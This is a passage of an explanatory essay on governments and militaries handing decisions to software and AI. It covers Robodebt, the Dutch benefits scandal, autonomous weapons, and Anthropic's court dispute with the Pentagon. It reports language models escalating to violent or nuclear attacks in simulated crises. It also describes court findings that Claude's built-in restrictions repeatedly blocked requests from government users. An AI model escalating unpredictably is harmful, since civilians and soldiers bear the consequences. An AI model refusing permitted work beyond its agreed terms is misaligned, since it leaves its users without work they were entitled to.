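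In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year. By January, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Charities, the staff union and members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals all objected. When the tribunal rejected a debt calculated by averaging, the department corrected that case and kept using the method on everyone else.

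In 2017, the government put a person back into the process by requiring a manual step before the software calculated a debt from averages. Over the next three financial years, averaging was still used in 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations, and the method was unlawful even with a person involved.

Two recipients took the government to court in 2019. That September, its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November and closed the scheme in June 2020. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a later minister said that the scheme had unlawfully raised debts against some 526,000 people. This is more than the number repaid,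 presumably because many of them had never paid. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Robodebt failed even as a way to save money. The Attorney-General's Department puts its budgeted savings at A$4.77 billion. It actually saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. But the government had already counted the budgeted savings in its plan to balance the budget, so ending the scheme would have meant admitting a shortfall. Promised savings can therefore discourage an institution from reversing a decision to automate, somewhat as competition does in a market.

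### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials still examined the riskiest applications by hand, but the model didn't show them why it had given an application a high score.

According to an official account published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, a 2022 analysis found that the people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. At least one of the model's indicators had a discriminatory effect. Officials had also used the scores for purposes beyond choosing which applications to examine.

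The tax office could then demand back the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000, from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A missing document could therefore ruin a family. Legislators and officials had made these rules, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the harshest of them until October 2019.

DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. An earlier DutchNews.nl article says the office admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

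It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Investigators also targeted all the clients of certain childcare agencies at once, which they could do without a risk score. The consultancy PwC found in 2023 that the tax office had not cut or stopped anyone's benefits as a direct result of using the scores in joint work with other bodies. The case is stronger evidence that human review can exist in name only than that the model caused the harm.

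In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax office, and one of the office's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate a group of parents. Her superiors did not act on the advice. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. A House of Representatives inquiry delivered its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

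A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, examined why it had happened. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"), blames budget cuts and the practice of justifying anti-fraud work by the money it would recover, which gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. The report also blames members of parliament and journalists for pushing for a tougher policy.

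Both countries used much simpler systems than today's AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the Dutch model gave each application a score. The two cases are good evidence of how agencies behave under pressure, but the systems were so simple that they can't show how well a modern one would decide. An AI model that could read payslips might have avoided Robodebt's main error, but its mistakes would be harder to find than those in Robodebt's averaging, which anyone could check with a calculator and a year's payslips.

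### Generative AI and agents in government

Agencies now use generative AI in similar work, mostly to prepare decisions that people still make. Britain's Home Office had a large backlog of asylum claims when it published an evaluation in April 2025 of a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. About 9 per cent of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. A caseworker still decides each claim, but one who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

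In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, had an AI model look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary and valued over 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer who wrote the code told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow its recommendations. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled about two dozen of the flagged contracts, but could not determine whether it had done so because the AI flagged them. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, which left little time to check the AI's work.

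The same department also uses automated tools to process veterans' benefit claims. Officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process them (*AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles, 2026). Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said some employees had reported that the technology was producing incorrect information, and Democrats worried about staffing levels. Even if the department keeps human processors, it could employ fewer of them or give each one less time to spot errors.

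Even an agency's own auditors may struggle to tell what it has delegated. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration told the agency to set up an AI governance board, write a generative AI strategy and better classify its high-impact uses of AI. Without a reliable list of those uses, Congress and the public cannot know which decisions to ask about.

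### How often officials overrule the software

Agency records show that some officials almost never change an automated result. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely a violent partner is to attack again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its score about 95 per cent of the time.

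Judges are more independent than clerks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges departed from a risk assessment tool's recommendations in 30 per cent of cases. Several other studies in the review found that people often overrode such advice. Judges have legal training and secure jobs, and overruling a computer is unlikely to get them into trouble. A Polish clerk with a queue of people waiting and a supervisor to satisfy had more reason to accept the computer's result.

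These rates don't measure how much the software influenced anyone. A judge who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same view alone, and a clerk may keep a result because it is right. To measure influence, researchers have to compare officials who see the recommendation with similar officials who don't. The political scientist Kosuke Imai and colleagues did this in a Wisconsin court and found that showing a judge the risk score had little overall effect on decisions.

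Overruling algorithms more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The paper suggests that people may overrule software partly to protect their reputations, because a worker who never does may struggle to justify keeping the job. *Man and machine* notes evidence, from a study of only 62 judges, that some judges outperform the algorithm, perhaps because they are better at using information it lacks.

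Officials can catch a system's errors when they have other information about the case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see both the report and a computed risk score. Researchers found that when a fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Under Robodebt, by contrast, staff were told to disregard evidence in the file.

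Officials may also work around software without formally overruling it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in an American police department and a criminal court, where staff resisted such tools. Where the tools became established, staff tended to use their judgment in less visible parts of the work instead. A low override rate could therefore hide some human control, which a claimant would find hard to see or challenge.

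### Whether the public objected

Most Americans don't want AI alone to decide matters such as parole, but an agency can avoid such objections if people don't know what it is doing. Australians could not have objected to income averaging when Robodebt began, because even the proposal to Cabinet had left it out. The royal commission thought that openly trying to change the law would certainly have met public and parliamentary opposition.

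Secrecy no longer explains why the scheme survived after early 2017. Its victims and their supporters objected loudly for almost three years, but the government kept it running and won an election in May 2019. Voters had many other concerns, and most had never received a debt notice. Ministers had also presented the scheme as protecting taxpayers from cheats, so some voters may have supported that goal without caring whether a person or a machine made the decisions.

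Dutch politicians and journalists had demanded tough action on fraud, and few people protested until the harm to families became widely known. Parents did not know how the model scored them, but the severity of the rules was public knowledge. Outrage over the harm eventually brought down the government, but it came years too late for families that had already lost their savings or homes.

Openness about automation would help most where people would object if they knew about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments announce when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules for experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. These measures might have stopped Robodebt in 2015, but by 2017 the government was choosing to ignore the many warnings it already had.

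Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes. A minister who needs savings and sees votes in being tough on welfare could still approve a similar scheme, and might now be able to do so openly.

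## What militaries have handed to AI, and what limits remain

Unlike a benefits agency, a military has rivals. A ship's crew that takes ten extra seconds to respond to an incoming missile may lose the ship. If competition forces any institution to delegate decisions to AI against its own wishes, we would expect to see this in militaries.

### Speed, jamming and scale

Suppose a warship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres a second, which will arrive in about 29 seconds. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to launch and reach it, the crew has 14 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, she has 1.4 seconds per decision. An enemy can therefore sink the ship by firing more missiles at once, unless the crew lets software decide when to shoot.

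The speed argument for delegation is that a military that waits for a person's approval may lose an engagement to an opponent that decides in seconds. This applies even if the opponent's weapons are fast but not autonomous, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove this reason to delegate.

Jamming gives armies another reason to hand control to software. An operator who flies a drone by radio loses control when the enemy jams the signal, which often happens close to the target. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 30 seconds. Software that can steer for those 30 seconds lets the attack continue despite the jamming, but the operator can no longer call it off if a family walks into view.

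Scale also leaves less time for each decision. Ten officers who review 1,000 proposed targets in a 12-hour day have about seven minutes for each. If software proposes 10,000 targets, they have 43 seconds. But a target such as an ammunition store will usually still be there tomorrow, so the army could assign more officers or attack fewer targets a day. It would lose some momentum, but the ship's crew would lose their ship if they took longer to decide. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger in missile defence than in planned air strikes.

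### Why commanders hold back

Commanders also want weapons that do what they expect. A weapon that fires at the wrong moment can kill friendly troops or start a fight the government was trying to avoid. Officers are held responsible for the attacks they order, and few will want to take responsibility for one they could not foresee.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave. Unpredictability is a concern with simpler software too. Two automated defences that reacted to each other could produce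 a military version of the 2010 flash crash, and nobody could halt both militaries the way an exchange can halt trading.

Human judgment is most valuable when people have time to use it. The West Point cadets who caught an AI's mistakes had one aircraft to look at and seconds to do it, rather than ten missiles at 1.4 seconds each.

### Defensive systems

Navies accepted the speed argument decades ago. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, the American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without further human action. The crew can also switch the mode off, so a human is on the loop. In practice, the crew makes the important decision before the attack, when it judges that anything flying fast towards the ship is likely to be hostile.

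That judgment can be wrong. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and according to the British accident report, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot. A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2005 that the battery's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

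The board also pointed out that the Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 missions. Even a low rate of false alarms could therefore produce more alarms about friendly aircraft than about enemy missiles. For example, if the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms for nine real attacks, and an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five.

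But human control does not guarantee a correct decision either. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was under attack by small boats at the time. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

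### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack alone. Typically, an operator flies the drone, picks a target on a screen and locks on to it. Software then follows the target even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

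At those rates, an army needs about five to ten drones to hit one target when pilots fly them manually, but fewer than two when they use the software. Few commanders would refuse such an improvement while the enemy had it. But the human still chooses the target and delegates only the last stretch of flight.

Less is known about how often drones have chosen targets themselves. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had already carried out some attacks without human oversight. The company had an interest in impressing buyers, and outsiders can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person or the software selected the target. Target-locking, which leaves the choice of target to a person, is better documented.

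Engineers can sometimes overcome jamming without removing the human operator. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, through which the operator keeps control all the way to the target, though the cable limits range and can snag. Which solution armies choose will depend partly on cost, since an army that can cheaply add software to thousands of drones may not want to fit each one with kilometres of cable.

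### Lists of targets in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, people approved the strikes but may have had only nominal control over many of them. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. The officers said that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

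The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those mistakes.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The interviews are anonymous, and no outsider has published records of how long analysts spent on each case. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about how thoroughly that person checked them first.

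According to the interviews, the army often attacked suspects at home at night, when waiting another hour for a proper check would rarely have put a soldier in danger, so the speed of the enemy can't explain a 20-second review. One officer described superiors who kept demanding more targets. Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year previously. At that rate, the human check becomes the slowest step, and commanders who want more strikes have a reason to shorten it.

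### American strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's Claude. The military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

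That is one target every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Different teams can review targets at the same time, and planners had probably approved many of them before the war. To judge whether people really made the final decision, outsiders would need to know how many suggestions the reviewers rejected and what evidence they saw.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site. The report did not establish that AI had chosen the target. Still, the case shows a weakness in human approval, since an officer who has to approve a strike quickly will seldom check whether a database is years old.

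### What American policy requires

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then selects the specific target without them.

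The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision are exempt from these reviews, although the argument for delegating decisions to gain speed is strongest there. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent, which is when the pressure to waive them will be greatest.

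A directive is also easier to change than a law. The secretary can revise it without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Because no American statute bans autonomous weapons outright, a contract with those terms would allow any use the directive allows, even if the directive is revised after the contract is signed.

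Rivals have agreed on more about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The promise is easier to keep because, as Fujimoto and Benz explain, nuclear powers have long relied on being able to strike back after an attack. A country whose submarines will survive a first strike can wait for its president to decide, so speed is a weaker reason to delegate the decision to AI.

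### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. In 2019, it agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Many governments favour a treaty banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating the rest.

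The group's mandate was to settle the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The General Assembly, which can pass non-binding resolutions by majority vote, has been more supportive. In a committee vote in November 2025, 156 countries backed a resolution on the subject. Five opposed it, including the United States and Russia, two of the countries whose restraint would matter most.

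Willing governments could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but a country that expected to fight a non-member would still have to consider the enemy's weapons.

Even countries that wanted a ban would struggle to check that others obeyed it. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem with a Cold War treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can determine what an AI system will do, and an army could install autonomous targeting on a permitted drone after the inspectors had left. In an assurance problem, doubt about whether others are complying can be enough to lead countries to arm.

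### The two limits that Anthropic kept

There was no treaty and the directive was flexible, so for a time the firmest limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude, a leading AI model, was a clause in its contract with the supplier, Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

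In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As models improve, the objection about reliability could disappear, but the one about surveillance would become more serious.

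Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Fox News, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing less about the military's current plans than about who could stop it from pursuing the prohibited uses later.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

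Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

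The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could still supply other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

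On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it.

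Fortune (2026) reports that the government's lawyers also called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. If the Pentagon can't evaluate any of them, that is a reason to be careful about letting any supplier's model select targets.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue there covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial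 version. Lin had considered the same incident and found no sign of malice.

The majority did not think malice was necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also answered the point about switching off the model, reasoning that the Pentagon would need new versions, whose behavior Anthropic would shape through training.

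The judges gave weight to a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor in January about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny identifies the operation, based on press reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the majority still thought the exchange left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

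The courts' readings of the two laws can both be right, since only one of the laws requires an adversary. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had excluded Anthropic only for rejecting a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, like the acts of sabotage listed beside it, and not a company's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had indicated which threats it meant.

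On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also open as of October.

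### How much a supplier can prevent

Anthropic's clause bound the Pentagon only as long as it wanted Claude enough to accept the clause. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If several firms offer models of similar quality, one firm's refusal mostly shifts the work to another.

Google had a similar experience in 2018, when it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies took over, and Maven grew into the system that the military used against Iran. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A company that refuses can delay a project and raise its cost, but it also gives a rival an opportunity, much as one firm's restraint does in the first hiring game.

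A supplier has more power when it is hard to replace. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that switching was a burden. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list five ways in which a supplier can shape military decisions without commanding anyone:

- It can build refusals into the model or its terms of service.
- It can change how the model behaves by updating it.
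- It can withdraw the product, or threaten to.
- It can leave the military unable to find out why the model refused or altered something.
- It can become so familiar that officers adapt their own habits to what the product allows.

They want governments to keep the rules, records and final approval in their own systems, and to treat each company's model as a replaceable part. This design would help keep officers in charge, because a model's output could not trigger an attack without their approval. It would also leave suppliers little ability to impose limits. A government that wanted fewer human checks could remove them from its own system, and no company would be in a position to object.

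Employees may have more influence than any one company if they act across the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. If they had persuaded all three companies to insist on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had far fewer alternative suppliers, though competition law could complicate such an agreement between the companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, in which case the public would hear less about what the military had asked for.

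### The case for elected authorities

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A company with different values could use the same power to stop a war that most citizens supported, or to favour one side in it.

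The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier of essential technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because officers in the middle of an operation need to be able to predict what the technology will do.

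The argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It gives less support to Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The company also did not claim a right to direct operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic had sought an "approval role", but he later said this claim came from the company's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

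Appealing to elected authority also leaves open whether Congress or the president should decide. Congress has not voted on whether the military may use AI for the two purposes in dispute, so "lawful" here mostly means what the president and the secretary permit. Their choice may not match what voters want, since the ITIF poll from that February found that most Americans thought technology companies should be allowed to set limits on AI. A statute requiring human approval for lethal attacks, with an exception for missile defence, would bind every supplier and secretary. It would also meet the government's objection, because elected representatives would have set the limit.

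## Whether majorities can restrain delegation

Three-quarters of Americans want human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, yet no statute requires it. Political scientists have long studied how often majorities get the laws they want but disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have.

### Whose opinions predict policy

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected survey answers on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. He recorded how many people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income supported each proposal, and whether the government adopted it within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page added interest groups' positions and concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

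They also found that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. A firm usually needs no new law to delegate a decision to AI, while people who object usually need one to stop it, so a system that blocks most popular changes favours whoever acts first. The same inertia protects older rules. Where a law already says that a judge must pass sentence, supporters of AI have to change it.

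Gilens's claim about unequal influence is more disputed. People on middle and high incomes mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whom politicians are following. Gilens therefore looked only at proposals where support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice can hide real influence.

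Suppose that every extra 20 points of support among poor people raises a proposal's chance of adoption by 10 points, and that proposals the rich like better are, for other reasons, somewhat more likely to be adopted.

| | Support among poor people | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich people like it more** | 20% | 35% |
| **Rich people like it more** | 40% | 45% |
| **Poor people like it more** | 60% | 30% |
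| **Poor people like it more** | 80% | 40% |

Within each pair, the proposal that more poor people support has the better chance of being adopted. But the best-fitting straight line through all four points is flat, so a researcher who pooled them would conclude that poor people's opinions made no difference. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Enns doesn't claim that politicians listen to everyone equally. In his simulations, an analysis that avoided the paradox made both groups look influential even when politicians ignored one completely, because the groups' opinions are too similar for these data to separate. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy about as well as the positions of business groups did.

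*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, uses a simpler method on the same data, counting how often the middle class and the rich each got their way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens had already answered an earlier paper by Enns. He argues that getting what you want is different from having influence. If a cleaner and a banker want the same law, the cleaner gets what she wants when it passes, even if politicians listened only to the banker. She can tell how much her own opinion counts when the two disagree.

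These data don't cover the very rich. The 90th percentile of family income was just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns points out two teachers could earn together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asks Enns whether the broad political conclusion changes, since he thinks influence must rise steeply within the top tenth. Enns agrees that it probably does. The investors and executives who gain most from AI are among the very rich, so this research doesn't show how a majority would fare against them, though it does give reason to doubt that the majority has no influence.

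### Why strong majorities can be weak

In a 2003 review, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that policy followed public opinion more closely on salient issues, meaning those that the public considers important. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with policy on 39 questions across the American states and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though the match was better on salient issues. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best in "quiet politics", where few voters are paying attention.

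Suppose 80 of 100 voters want a law requiring a person to review every refused loan, and 20 oppose it. If only one supporter would change her vote over the issue, but two opponents who work for banks would change theirs, a politician who backs the law loses one vote overall.

These studies find that opinion and policy move together, but this could also happen because voters follow their leaders. Experiments on decision-makers avoid that problem. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites three. Chu and Recchia showed politicians polling data and found that it changed their views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg found that public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Smetana and colleagues found that public preferences could affect British parliamentarians' and officials' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

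If public opinion can influence officials on nuclear weapons, where they might be expected to trust their own expertise, it could presumably influence them on benefits software. But the researchers told politicians in these experiments what the public thought, and few politicians know what their constituents think about a particular algorithm. The politicians also responded without generals or donors arguing the other side.

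Another problem is that American voters don't know which party to reward. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. According to Fortune, 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

A party usually takes up a cause because it expects to gain votes or fears losing them. Someone who thinks both parties would handle AI badly will choose between them on other issues, such as prices or abortion, so neither gains or loses her vote over AI. Democrats and Republicans also broadly agree on human control, which gives the parties less reason to fight about it. But the group that trusts neither party on AI is large, at 39 per cent, and a party that earned its trust could gain many votes.

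### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

In November 2026, American voters usually acted on their doubts about AI when they could vote on the issue directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres, the large computing warehouses that AI runs on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of such developments.

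It is less clear how much AI affected the choice of candidates. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, said AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 per cent. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. Both can be true, because a voter whose main concern is the cost of living may also blame a data centre for her electricity bill. The exit polls also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates.

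Democrats won back Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) adds that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that the magazine rated as strongly pro-AI. This would suggest that those records hurt them only if Republicans with such records lost more often than other Republicans in similar seats. If about 87 per cent of the Republicans in close races had such records, one would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to have them even if the records made no difference.

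Opposition to data centres is also a poor substitute for opposition to delegation. People objected to water use, land use and higher bills as well as to AI. A town can refuse a data centre, but the software that rejects a resident's loan can run in another state. Still, some of the anger was about control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event covered by Mills that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control".

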